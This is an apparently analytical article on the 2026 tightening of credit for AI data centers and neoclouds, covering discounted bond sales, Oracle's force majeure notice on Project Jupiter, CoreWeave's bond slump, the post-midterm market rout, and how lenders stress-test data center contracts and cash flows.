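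### Developers sell bonds at a discount

In July investors were still competing to lend to some neoclouds. Nebius said its first secured loan, for $775 million, was "significantly oversubscribed".

Lenders had become slightly more cautious by mid-August, when Zenith Arc, a developer backed by the investment firm Coatue and the neocloud Fluidstack, sold bonds at 99.5 cents on the dollar. The bonds were to fund a data center that the trading firm Jane Street will rent. The discount was a small concession, since a developer selling at that price receives $995 million for every $1 billion it has to repay. But once the bonds started trading, their yield rose above that of older bonds with the same rating, so the first buyers had a loss on paper.

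Losses like that give investors a reason to wait. John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management complained in October that banks and borrowers didn't mind selling new debt at higher yields, even though this pushed down the price of bonds that investors had just bought. According to 金融界, he said an investor could like a deal in the long run and still not want to be first. A discount partly compensates investors for the risk that the next deal will be cheaper.

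CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that now develops data centers, had to offer more. CleanSpark (2026) announced on September 18 that it had priced $2.276 billion of senior secured notes to fund its campus in Sandersville, Georgia. NewsBTC's *CleanSpark Prices $2.276B Secured Notes For Sandersville Data Center* (2026) lists a 7.875 percent coupon and a 2031 maturity. Investors paid 98.5 cents on the dollar, so CleanSpark received about $34 million less than it owes. It also agreed to repay some of the principal before 2031, which leaves less to refinance at maturity.

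Meta is the tenant, and having a hyperscaler as tenant had usually been enough to reassure investors. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* treats the concessions as one of the clearest signs that financing had become harder. A tenant's credit doesn't help investors much until the building is finished, and they had become more worried that developers would finish late.

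Asset managers placed about $10 billion of orders at that price, more than four times the amount on sale, according to 东方财富网's *Meta关联数据中心垃圾债因需求火爆而溢价发行* (2026). Investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of it, so the true demand was probably smaller. Even so, CleanSpark had no shortage of lenders, though it could no longer borrow at the rates of a few months earlier.

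Data center borrowers paid less in June than in late September. *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a yield of 6.25 percent on a June deal for a Texas site with a 15-year Amazon lease. The same month, Applied Digital paid 7 percent on bonds for a site that CoreWeave rents, down from 10 percent the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). In late September, a Blue Owl affiliate and its partners paid 9.25 percent to borrow for another CoreWeave site, near Richmond, Virginia.

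| Developer | Month in 2026 | Tenant | Amount | Yield at sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher Digital | June | Amazon | $810 million | 6.25% |
| CleanSpark | September | Meta | $2.276 billion | 8.25% |
| Applied Digital | June | CoreWeave | $1.59 billion | 7% |
| Blue Owl affiliate and partners | September | CoreWeave | $1.1 billion | 9.25% |

Yields were about two percentage points higher in September whether the tenant was a hyperscaler or CoreWeave. This suggests that investors wanted higher yields for construction risk in general, in addition to any doubts they had about CoreWeave. However, the developers and sites differ within each pair, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

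The Virginia bonds still depended on CoreWeave's credit, and they yielded about 2.7 percentage points more than the average bond with the same rating, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI算力融资正被重新定价* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. CoreWeave has leased all 76 megawatts for 15 years at a total of $2.94 billion, which would more than cover the $1.1 billion of principal if CoreWeave pays. S&P rated the bonds BB-, three steps below investment grade, and said a key risk was their dependence on a single tenant with a speculative rating.

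All four high-yield data center bonds since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of ten in the previous 12 months, according to Morgan Stanley data reported by 华尔街见闻. Four is a small number, and discounts were not new. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler worked on a $2.35 billion Applied Digital bond that sold at 97 cents on the dollar, a bigger discount than CleanSpark's, and a $2.15 billion Applied Digital bond that sold at 98. But investors had now come to expect a discount on every deal.

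Connor Minnaar, a portfolio manager at Manulife Investment Management, said investors had been much more willing to accept weak terms at the start of the year. He didn't think higher borrowing costs would stop many projects yet, because developers cared more about opening quickly. At some point, though, higher interest leaves the owners too little profit. If a project returns 12 percent on its cost and the developer borrows at 8 percent, each $1 billion of debt leaves the owners $40 million a year. At 11 percent it leaves $10 million, which a modest delay or cost overrun could use up.

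In August, Nebius borrowed another way, raising $5.75 billion from convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. *Nebius Rises 4% Despite Adding $5.75B in Convertible Debt* (Moadel, 2026) reports that the sale exceeded a target Nebius had already increased, and that its shares rose 4 percent. Buyers of convertibles profit if the share price rises, so they may lend to a company whose ordinary bonds they would avoid. But a fall in AI shares would make this money harder to raise.

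### Oracle's force majeure notice

On September 24, Reuters reported that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt campus that a Blue Owl subsidiary is building in New Mexico. A company sends such a notice to claim that events outside its control excuse it from a contractual duty or let it perform the duty later. Oracle cited possible delays in getting power. The campus is supposed to run on gas-powered fuel cells, and *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) describes setbacks with the gas supply.

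Bloomberg reported that Oracle wanted to postpone payments if the campus didn't open in 2028 as planned. Oracle wasn't trying to leave the project. The company said that "Project Jupiter remains on our planned schedule", and Blue Owl said the notice didn't change anyone's financial commitments. Oracle's shares still fell by 3 to 4 percent.

A person familiar with the contract gave Reuters three reasons why the lenders were safer than the notice made them sound: Oracle is responsible for securing the power, it can't end the lease under any circumstances, and it has to pay the cost of the debt (BNN Bloomberg, *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data centre project over power delays*, 2026). People familiar with the loan similarly told The Information that Oracle would owe the rent even if the site never got power.

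Blue Owl, which has about $3 billion of its own money in the project, would bear most of the immediate cost of a delay. It earns 9 percent on that money during construction and expects about 11 percent afterwards, so for each year of delay it would earn roughly $270 million instead of $330 million. It would still receive the higher rent for the full contract period, but starting later.

A lease with no exit protects lenders if Oracle changes its mind, but does much less for them if Oracle runs out of money. Wheatley reports that Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in its latest quarter, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, and that its operations fell $5 billion short of covering its investment. KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader said Oracle had the weakest cash position of the major hyperscalers.

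Banks were struggling to sell the project's $18 billion of loans even before the notice. On September 19, 华尔街见闻 reported that the loans were selling slowly at a discount. Each cent on the dollar of discount comes to $180 million. The notice made the loans harder to sell because buyers now had to read the lease closely and decide whether Oracle's argument could succeed.

The Information soon reported that three banks had become more careful about lending to data centers. All three had helped arrange large loans for sites tied to Oracle.

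| Bank | Oracle-linked financing it helped lead |
|---|---|
| Société Générale | $7.1 billion for the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's program with Oracle |
| MUFG | $38 billion for two other projects, jointly with JPMorgan |
| SMBC | $18 billion for the New Mexico project |

These financings add up to $63.1 billion. The reporting doesn't give the share that each bank still held. Anyone who wanted to sell part of the $38 billion had to find investors willing to rely on Oracle's rent, and those investors could already get the same exposure at a discount through the New Mexico financing. The lead banks had too much exposure to Oracle, even if each lease was sound.

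The evidence for the banks' caution comes from two unnamed people, and being more careful could mean anything from asking for an extra clause to refusing new loans. As of about the start of October, no major deal had yet been withdrawn and no bank had abandoned an active loan sale because of weak demand, according to the same reporting. One banker expected some lenders to ask for stronger protection after Oracle's notice.

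### CoreWeave's bonds fall

CoreWeave's bonds dropped sharply in mid-October. One unsecured bond yielded more than 15 percent, which investors regard as distressed, and the company's shares lost almost a quarter of their value in a week. Parekh draws these figures from the *Financial Times* and Axios. He also cites a *New York Times* report that CoreWeave had $72 billion of liabilities and that bond investors were pricing in a more than 60 percent chance that it would miss its obligations.

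A 15 percent yield implies roughly a 60 percent chance of default over five years. If a government bond yields 5 percent, the spread is 10 percentage points. If investors expect to lose 60 cents on the dollar in a default, that spread implies about a 17 percent chance of default each year (10 divided by 0.6), which compounds to about 60 percent over five years.

The 60 percent estimate depends heavily on how much bondholders expect to recover in a default. CoreWeave's secured lenders are repaid first, so bondholders might lose 80 cents on the dollar instead of 60. The same yield would then imply a default chance of about 12.5 percent a year, or 49 percent over five years. The market was clearly worried, but part of the yield also compensates investors for holding a bond that is volatile and hard to sell, so the 60 percent figure is not a simple forecast of default.

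Investors had long-standing reasons for concern. CoreWeave rents data centers for 15 years or more and sells the computing power under shorter contracts, so it could still owe rent after its customers leave. Some investors compared it to WeWork, which signed long leases on offices and rented them out for short periods. CoreWeave rejected the comparison, and its chief executive called the market moves irrational. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended CoreWeave, and its shares recovered somewhat.

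CoreWeave's second-quarter revenue still more than doubled from a year earlier, to $2.575 billion, and it had $104 billion of unfilled orders. But it needs to borrow more to fill them, and a bond yield of 15 percent suggests that new unsecured debt might be expensive. Secured loans would be cheaper, but each one puts more of the company's assets out of reach of its unsecured bondholders.

A selloff in shares related to AI infrastructure followed the fall in CoreWeave's bonds, Reuters reported in *Nebius gets $3.5 billion Citi facility for data center growth* (2026). Confusion over OpenAI's revenue forecasts made investors more nervous. Three AI infrastructure companies, Elice, Firmus Grid and Nscale, had difficulty with their share offerings, and SB Energy, a SoftBank company with $174 billion still to raise, put its own on hold. Share offerings matter to lenders because they rely on shareholders'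 money to absorb the first losses.

A data center executive told the *Financial Times* that "it's much harder today to finance a data centre". Construction problems were part of the reason. The data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large projects that had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and analysts at Bernstein thought only about 35 percent of the planned US pipeline was credible.

### Nebius borrows for a year

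On October 22, Nebius announced a 364-day, $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup for data centers and chips. Its interest rate starts at 2.75 percentage points over SOFR and can rise to 3.50 points, according to Morningstar's *Nebius Shares Down on $3.5 Billion Loan for Data Centers, GPUs* (2026). Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) describes the loan as bridge financing, meaning short-term debt that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term debt. It explains that high-yield investors were waiting for the midterm elections to pass.

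Nebius's rate was low for a neocloud. In August, CoreWeave had agreed to pay 5.5 percentage points over SOFR on a loan of about five years. Citigroup could charge less partly because it takes on Nebius's credit risk for only one year. The interest above SOFR for that year comes to between $96 million and $123 million.

In return, Nebius took on refinancing risk. It has to repay or replace the loan by October 2027, though the chips and buildings it is funding should last much longer. If the high-yield market has recovered by then, Nebius can sell long-term bonds and will have saved money by waiting. If not, it will need $3.5 billion from its cash, customer prepayments or new shares, or an extension on whatever terms Citigroup offers. Its shares fell 7.3 percent on the day but were still up 90 percent for the year.

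The loan was also small compared with what Nebius still needed. Its chief executive said the company had raised perhaps 20 percent of the roughly $250 billion it needs for 5 gigawatts of capacity, which leaves about $200 billion, or 57 more loans of this size.

Jensen Huang argued the same day that neoclouds had more customers than they could serve and lacked only the capital to grow. 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)获花旗35亿美元贷款 黄仁勋口中的AI云扩产"钱荒"迎来转机* (2026) quotes him as saying that demand for capital far exceeded supply. Nvidia sells these companies most of their chips, so he has an obvious interest in their ability to borrow. He may be right about demand in 2026, but lenders need customers who will still be paying in 2030, and many lenders had begun to doubt that they would.

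### Banks and insurers approach their limits

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, warned clients in late October that the market might not be able to absorb all the upcoming debt. Its analyst Tucker Roberts expected neoclouds to need hyperscalers and chipmakers to support most of their future borrowing, through guarantees, long contracts or just the expectation of a rescue. He argued that finding a strong company to guarantee a loan would eventually be easier than finding investors who wanted more debt that relied on the same few companies.

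This worry is separate from whether Broadcom or Google can honor its guarantees. An investor could be sure that Broadcom will pay and still refuse another Broadcom-backed loan because the fund has reached its limit on exposure to Broadcom. Roberts was not predicting a credit crunch. But 金融界 reports that prices for credit default swaps on Oracle, SpaceX, Nvidia and Meta had recently reached records. Hedging by banks that already held a lot of this debt may explain part of the rise.

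Some lenders confirmed that they had little capacity left for new loans. The head of technology lending at a large European bank said the bank was close to its limit, and that selling loans or passing on their risk could take five months. A bank that takes that long can reuse the same capacity only about twice a year. Months earlier, insurers that normally take on part of the risk had told the broker Willis Towers Watson that they were at or near their limits.

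Pimco had meanwhile sold about half of its Hyperion bonds. It had a large profit to take, and few funds would want to keep so much of one issue, so it may not have sold out of worry about Meta. But the sales meant that other investors took on about $9 billion of existing AI debt while companies were trying to sell them new bonds.

Lenders also checked contracts more closely for terms that let a customer leave. One hedge fund turned down a data center deal because a party to the contract could withdraw if the project ran more than three months late. A lawyer at a top-ten firm had seen contracts that let the computing customer leave after a 180-day delay. Anthropic can abandon its $45 billion contract with Nscale if a major project in West Virginia is delayed. Oracle's lease in New Mexico apparently has no such term, but Oracle's notice led investors to check whether other leases did.

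KKR was avoiding data centers in remote areas because there might be no demand for them when their leases ended, and Carlyle had passed on several recent deals, according to people familiar with the firms. Armen Panossian, co-chief executive of Oaktree, said his firm had become very careful about the quality of the assets behind each loan. He thought wider spreads meant either that the credit market could absorb little more debt or that investors had started to worry about hidden risks.

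Companies that borrowed without a strong sponsor paid heavily. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to increase the discount and interest on a $5 billion loan for Volta Infrastructure, a neocloud, pushing the loan's yield above 11 percent. At least 18 data center financings in the junk bond and lower-rated loan markets had double-digit yields. More than 30 bankers, asset managers and other people involved in recent deals said raising money was clearly harder than it had been a few months before. Most were unnamed, but the prices of completed deals support what they said.

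The largest technology companies could still borrow almost as much as they wanted, and did so that same week, but at higher rates. The average yield on investment-grade technology bonds was about 6 percent, up 1.4 percentage points in a year. A company such as Meta can easily afford that. The higher yields were a problem for developers because investors could now earn 6 percent from investment-grade companies without waiting for anyone to finish a building.

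## The midterm elections and the stock market fall of November 5, 2026

High-yield investors had been waiting until after the midterm elections to buy more data center bonds. But many of the winners on November 3 had promised to pause data center construction, which gave investors a new risk to consider. Shares in data center suppliers fell on November 4 while the wider market rallied, and nearly all technology shares fell on November 5.

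### November 3: voters turn against data centers

Democrats won both houses of Congress and the governorships of Texas and Georgia. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising an "immediate moratorium on data centers". In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms campaigned for a statewide pause, as Mesa recounts in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (2026). In 12 states, the winning or leading candidate for governor had called for a pause, according to The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry*. One was New Mexico, the site of Oracle's Project Jupiter.

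Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centers, the largest wave of such votes on record according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). They voted against data centers on 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio towns that banned data centers outright and four that banned any using more than 25 megawatts. A 200-megawatt campus for training AI models would use eight times that limit. A developer can still build in the next county, though, and some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

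### November 4: suppliers fall while the market rallies

Most investors welcomed the result at first. The Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 3 percent, its best day after a midterm election in 44 years, according to *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026). Oil fell more than 8 percent on hopes that the Iran war would end sooner, and investors expected a divided government to bring steadier policy.

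Hyperscaler shares rose partly because a slower buildout would let these companies spend less cash, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data centre stocks tumble* (2026). Companies that depend on new construction fell on the same prospect. Hut 8, a data center operator, fell 23 percent, the power company Vistra fell 14 percent, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, fell 13 percent. CoreWeave fell around 10 percent, according to CNBC figures in EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026).

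### November 5: the rout

Asian markets fell overnight, with South Korea's main index down 5.3 percent, and the selling spread to New York. The Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 5.5 percent, its worst day since April 2025. It closed nearly 12 percent below its October 6 record, which put it in a correction (a fall of at least 10 percent from a recent peak). The Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest nonfinancial companies, fell 6.4 percent, its worst day since March 2020. Shares of Nebius fell 15 percent.

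The last column of the table compounds the two daily changes.

| Share or index | November 4 | November 5 | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +6.7% | −3.6% | +3% |
| Amazon | +6.1% | −2.2% | +4% |
| Alphabet | +3.2% | −2.2% | +1% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.4% | −5.5% | −4% |
| Nvidia | −3.2% | −9.3% | −12% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor index | −3.1% | −12.3% | −15% |
| AMD | +1% | −17% | −16% |
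| CoreWeave | about −10% | −10% | −19% |

Even after the rout, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet were worth more than on Election Day. The chipmakers and CoreWeave were worth much less.

News outlets reported the losses differently. *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, gives $2.5 trillion as the loss on the Nasdaq 100. *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*, a CNN story carried by KSL, gives the same figure for the Nasdaq Composite. Gioino puts the loss for all US stocks at roughly $3 trillion as of Thursday afternoon. The $2.5 trillion figure seems to match the Nasdaq 100. *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections* (Almazora, 2026) reports that when the index was down 5.2 percent that day, it was on pace to lose more than $2 trillion. At the same rate, a 6.4 percent fall comes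 to about $2.5 trillion. The Composite contains those companies and thousands more, so its loss was probably somewhat larger.

### Why analysts blamed the election

Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at JonesTrading, said the lasting theme of the election would be a slower data center buildout. Melissa Brown of the investment software company SimCorp doubted that the new officeholders could stop construction altogether. But she thought any slowdown would worry investors, because the growth they expected from AI depended on building quickly.

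The most likely change in Congress was closer oversight. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey as saying that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Subpoenas can embarrass a company but can't stop it from building. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a national moratorium, which would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

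The states were a more immediate threat because they issue many of the permits. Goldman Sachs estimated that about 45 percent of planned US capacity was in states where Democrats could restrict development, including about 25 percent in Texas, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Companies most exposed to potential US data-center curbs after blue sweep* (2026). UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30 percent of the US capacity additions expected in 2028.

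The data center capacity at risk may only be delayed. Nomura thought the 2027 buildout was fairly safe because work on much of it had begun, and it thought approval delays were more likely to affect the 2028 buildout. Morgan Stanley later estimated that about 5 gigawatts would open in 2029 instead of 2028, but it expected developers to finish those projects.

### Which restrictions were law

| Restriction | Status on November 5 |
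|---|---|
| New York's moratorium on new hyperscale data centers | In force since July |
| Abbott's freeze on Texas environmental permits for data centers | In force since September 21, but lifted by November 16 |
| Local bans and size limits | Approved by voters, with some measures only advisory |
| Hinojosa's moratorium in Texas | Campaign promise; she takes office on January 19, 2027 |
| Bottoms's pause in Georgia | Campaign promise |
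| National moratorium | Proposal |

Texas already had a freeze when investors sold on November 5, and they feared a longer one. Abbott had told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits until data center projects completed audits by the grid operator and the water board. Hinojosa predicted that Abbott would drop the freeze right after the election. Abbott's office told the agency on November 13 that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and permits resumed within days, although the operator didn't plan to publish its findings until December 10. One of the first approvals was for a gas plant to supply a SpaceX data center. Analysts at TD Cowen thought lifting the freeze would push Democrats to demand a firmer stand from Hinojosa.

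Hinojosa's own moratorium would cover only new permits, and CNBC reported it would exempt projects already under construction. Its length is unclear. *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026) describes a moratorium that lasts until the Legislature meets in January, but the Legislature convenes a week before she takes office. She has also said it would last until lawmakers pass new protections. Bills they pass in the spring generally wouldn't take effect until September 1, 2027.

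Some of the laws she wants could matter more to lenders than the moratorium. She would make a data center's water contract unenforceable if it threatened a community's supply (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). If that applied to existing contracts, it could affect finished buildings that lenders had considered safe. She also wants to repeal the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, and 23 state senators, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee, support a repeal bill. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the computing equipment for a 200-megawatt campus costs $5.6 billion. The state's 6.25 percent sales tax would add $350 million to that.

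Limits on new construction can also help lenders. JPMorgan's analysts expected projects that already had approval to gain a significant advantage, and James Sullivan, who helps run the bank's research, said supply constraints had made existing capacity much more valuable. If a tenant left a finished data center, the owner would compete with fewer new buildings for a replacement, though a lender to a site that still needed permits would not benefit in this way.

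### Other explanations for the fall

The election explains the trading on November 4 better than the trading on November 5. On November 4, investors sold companies that need new construction and bought companies that might save money from a slowdown. On November 5, they sold both, although the election results hadn't changed. They also distinguished little between developers. Morgan Stanley considered Cipher Digital one of the developers most exposed to Texas and Applied Digital better insulated, but both stocks fell more than 14 percent.

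AI shares were also weak before the election. The Nasdaq 100 entered a correction on November 2. At the close on November 4, the Nasdaq Composite was still about 7 percent below its record, so more than half of its decline came before the rout. CoreWeave's shares had lost at least half their value since October 6, and no more than about a quarter of that loss came in the two days after the election.

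Investors already doubted that AI would earn enough to justify the spending on it. Interest rates were also high because the Federal Reserve had raised them in September and traders expected another increase in December. High rates made AI companies more vulnerable, but they don't explain why stocks fell on November 5. The ten-year Treasury yield fell that day to 4.84 percent, its lowest in two months, as investors moved into government bonds.

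Weak results from chip companies explain some of the selling. Qualcomm missed estimates on November 4 and said expensive memory chips were hurting sales, a week after Intel gave similar guidance. Qualcomm's shares fell 9.5 percent the next day. But AMD's shares fell 17 percent even though it had just forecast faster growth for 2027 than analysts expected. Investors seem to have sold chip shares as a group, perhaps because many had risen so much.

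### Overreaction or healthy slowdown?

Keith Lerner, chief investment officer at Truist Advisory Services, saw the week's moves as mostly a knee-jerk reaction and thought technology shares were becoming better value for long-term investors. Morgan Stanley also thought the selloff had gone too far because the major cloud companies were largely keeping their spending plans, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026).

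Another Morgan Stanley estimate supports this view. The bank had projected that US data centers could be 32 gigawatts short of electricity in 2028, more than six times the capacity it expected to be delayed by a year. The two figures measure different things, but some projects delayed a year by permitting might have spent that year waiting for power anyway.

Ed Yardeni, who runs Yardeni Research, welcomed a slowdown because he thought the buildout had become "too frenzied and speculative". Many lenders have reason to agree, since slower construction makes overbuilding less likely, and overbuilding would push down both rents and the resale price of chips.

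Lenders to unfinished projects have more to lose. The bonds for CleanSpark's Georgia campus, for instance, cost about $179 million a year in interest. A pause on new approvals might not affect that campus, but a one-year delay for any reason would leave CleanSpark owing the interest without receiving rent from Meta.

### How a fall in share prices reaches lenders

When a company's shares fall, it owes its lenders the same amount and keeps the money it raised by selling those shares. Lenders still care about the share price because shareholders take losses first, and because weak borrowers have to keep raising money.

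Suppose a neocloud owes $60 billion and its shares are worth $40 billion (both figures are invented). The business is then valued at $100 billion, which could fall by 40 percent before it was less than the debt. If the shares lose half their value, the business is valued at $80 billion, and a further fall of 25 percent would bring it down to the amount of the debt. Many credit investors use models that estimate default risk from this kind of comparison, so falling shares can quickly raise the price of insuring a company's debt. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt through credit default swaps (CDS) reached a record on November 5.

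A lender to a single project has less reason to worry about the owners' share prices. Its cushion is the money the owners have already put into the site, which doesn't shrink when their shares fall. But a fall may make it harder for them to pay for a cost overrun.

Raising money from shareholders also becomes more expensive. A company with 100 million shares at $100 each can raise $1 billion by selling 10 million new ones, which leaves its existing shareholders with 91 percent of the company. At $50 a share, it has to sell 20 million, and they keep only 83 percent. Those shareholders may prefer that the company borrow more or build less.

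If Nebius's share price is too low for holders of its August convertible bonds to want shares when the bonds mature, the company will have to repay them in cash. Its other lenders will then have to compete for repayment with bondholders they might have expected to become shareholders.

Companies may also postpone going public. SB Energy had already done so in October, and after the selloff some analysts wondered whether Anthropic would too. A delay would have worried many lenders, since Anthropic's payments support both data center loans and chip loans. Anthropic went ahead with its offering later in November.

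If falling shares make lenders hesitate, Nebius will find it harder to refinance its one-year loan from Citigroup, even though nothing has changed at its data centers. Sullivan told CNBC on November 5 that neocloud spreads had widened significantly and that neoclouds now paid substantially more than hyperscalers for new capital. The fall in shares was probably only part of the reason spreads widened, because lenders had been asking for better terms since August.

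### Tenants still owe the rent

A fall in a tenant's share price doesn't change its lease. Microsoft's shares fell 3.6 percent on November 5, but it can still pay for data centers out of its income from software and cloud services. Meta would probably have trouble paying the rent at Hyperion only after a long slump in advertising.

Tenants that rely on investors for cash, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and CoreWeave, are more vulnerable. Several months without new funding might stop them from paying rent, though one bad day in the stock market wouldn't.

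A neocloud can also lose income even when its customer has plenty of cash. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data center projects from Nebius, IREN and Nscale. A neocloud that can't raise the money to finish a site on time may lose revenue it was counting on to repay its lenders.

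## November 6 to 9, 2026: what banks and investors began to check

Lenders had only one full working day, Friday, November 6, to react to the rout before Reuters described their response on Monday morning. According to Reuters, some banks that had been lining up to finance AI deals a few weeks earlier were telling others in the market they would be reluctant to finance more. Lenders were also checking contracts for terms that let customers leave, and recalculating whether borrowers could pay their debts in a downturn.

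Most of this came from people whom Reuters did not name.

| What Reuters reported | Who said it |
|---|---|
| Banks were reluctant to finance more deals, even with guarantees from leading technology companies | Several unnamed banking and credit sources |
| The change had come in the past few days | Two unnamed sources |
| Lenders were stress-testing cash flows and checking contract terms | Two unnamed sources |
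| Debt investors' books had become full | Chris Poggi, a finance partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray |
| Most lenders would wait and see how AI growth fared after the election | Jay Bala, head of the investment firm AIP |
| Nebius had dropped a plan for a high-yield bond in October | One unnamed source |

Reuters didn't name any lender that had refused a loan, or any deal that had failed because of the rout. Banks earn fees for arranging AI loans, bond sales and share offerings, so they have a reason not to refuse this business lightly. But a bank loses nothing by merely saying it is reluctant, and doing so may help it get a higher interest rate or a stronger contract. The reporting is good evidence that lenders had become more nervous, but much weaker evidence that borrowers could no longer get money.

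### Why a guarantee might not be enough

Some lenders hesitated even over deals that Google or Anthropic had promised to support, according to the unnamed sources. Both companies declined to comment.

KBRA had rated Anthropic one step below investment grade, and the company had not yet gone public, so a lender's hesitation to rely on its promise was ordinary caution. Reluctance to lend with Google's support is more surprising. Google's parent, Alphabet, can easily pay the rent on a data center, so doubts about Google's credit probably don't explain the reluctance.

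Poggi said that after a year of "unbridled enthusiasm" for lending to neoclouds and data center developers, investors were deciding whether they had already lent as much as they would in 2026. If that is why they pulled back, some may lend again in January, when they have a new allowance. A lender that has lost confidence in the demand for AI will take longer to return.

A lender can also discover that it is closer to its risk limits than it thought. Hepp points out for Chicago Booth that an institution may own technology shares, infrastructure funds, private credit, insurers' securities and property debt and consider itself diversified, although all five may depend on demand for AI. Suppose a pension fund has $2 billion in each and limits its exposure to any single risk to $5 billion. Each holding is within the limit, but if the fund decides that AI demand is a single risk, its exposure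 is $10 billion and it can't buy more of any of them.

The guarantors also looked riskier than they had in the summer. In late October, Citadel Securities warned that even the technology giants could be drawn into the sector's troubles because they were backing so many projects with their own balance sheets. 金融界 reported that the cost of insuring the debt of Broadcom, SpaceX and Oracle had jumped to levels more common among junk-rated borrowers. Broadcom has promised to cover up to $29 billion of debt on Anthropic's chips, so a lender relying on that promise has to care what investors think of Broadcom.

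Bala expected most banks and credit investors to "take a wait and see approach" after the Democrats' victory. His firm manages about $300 million, roughly a hundredth of what Beignet borrowed for Hyperion, and he was predicting other lenders' behavior. Still, lenders lose very little by waiting when they can buy other bonds in the meantime. The delay can be very expensive for a developer, because it may have promised its tenant a finished building by a fixed date.

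### What lenders look for in the contracts

Reuters reported that lenders were examining terms covering the service the operator owes, its deadlines, and the conditions under which a large technology customer can reduce or end its commitment.

For example, a hypothetical data center might have a $1 billion loan at 9 percent and one customer that pays $200 million a year. After spending $88 million on power, staff and maintenance, it has $112 million left. It owes the lender $100 million in the first year, $90 million in interest and $10 million in principal, so the owner has $12 million to spare.

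This margin could easily disappear if a customer used its right to hand back part of the capacity. If the customer gave up a tenth, it would pay $180 million instead of $200 million. With the same running costs, the owner would have $92 million left and would be $8 million short.

If the customer can leave altogether, the lender needs to know how much the customer must pay to do so. A fee of one year's payments, or $200 million, would repay only a fifth of this loan, and the lender would then depend on the owner finding another customer. Meta's residual value guarantee at Hyperion protects bondholders better because its minimums are high enough to repay the debt.

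The operator's obligations matter because even a take-or-pay customer pays only for capacity that the operator delivers. A building's operator mainly has to provide reliable power and cooling, while a neocloud also has to keep the chips and the network running. Operators that fall short typically give the customer a credit on its bill. If the credits in this example came to 5 percent of the year's bill, or $10 million, the owner would still have $102 million, enough to pay the lender.

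Repeated failures are more dangerous if they let the customer end its contract. The lender could then lose the whole $200 million a year because of the operator's mistakes, even though the customer could easily afford to pay. A guarantee of the customer's payments might not help, because a customer that lawfully ends its contract owes nothing more. Lenders can reduce this risk by insisting on the right to bring in another operator before the customer may leave.

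Delays cost money even if the customer is willing to wait. If the owner has already drawn the whole $1 billion at 9 percent, a six-month delay adds $45 million of interest before the customer pays anything. The owner's planned surplus is $12 million a year, so it would need almost four years to make this up. Lenders might agree to add the $45 million to the loan, but the owner would then owe about $4 million more in interest each year.

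The same delay could cost far more than $45 million if the customer chose to leave. Some contracts allow the computing customer to do so after 180 days, slightly less than six months. A lender therefore has to compare the customer's deadline with the builder's. If the builder can finish as late as June without a penalty but the customer can leave in April, the owner could lose its customer and have no claim against the builder.

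The election made delays in data center construction more likely. Reuters reported that analysts at Baird named Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies that delays or moratoriums could affect. CoreWeave already had customers for far more computing power than it could supply, so a delay might postpone revenue and, depending on the contract, lose the company a customer.

### Would the cash survive a downturn?

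In a stress test, a lender recalculates a borrower's cash under worse conditions than the lender expects. The invented data center has $112 million in cash to cover $100 million in debt payments, a debt service coverage ratio of 1.12. It could still pay if its cash fell by 10 percent, to $100.8 million, but a 15 percent fall, to $95.2 million, would leave it $4.8 million short.

If the customer's bill fell by 8.4 percent, cash would fall by 15 percent. Running costs stay at $88 million whatever the customer pays, so the full $16.8 million of lost revenue would come out of the $112 million in cash.

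The table shows other problems for the same data center, one at a time.

| Event | Cash available in a year | Payments due | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | $112 million | $100 million | $12 million |
| Lender adds $45 million of interest to the loan after a delay | $112 million | $104 million | $8 million |
| Loan has a floating rate, which rises by one percentage point | $112 million | $110 million | $2 million |
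| Poor service costs 5 percent of the bill | $102 million | $100 million | $2 million |
| Customer gives up a tenth of the capacity | $92 million | $100 million | −$8 million |

The owner can survive any one of the first three problems, but any two together would leave it with too little money or just enough. At a ratio of 1.35, the minimum in CoreWeave's May and August loans, it would start with $135 million and still have about $115 million after a 15 percent fall.

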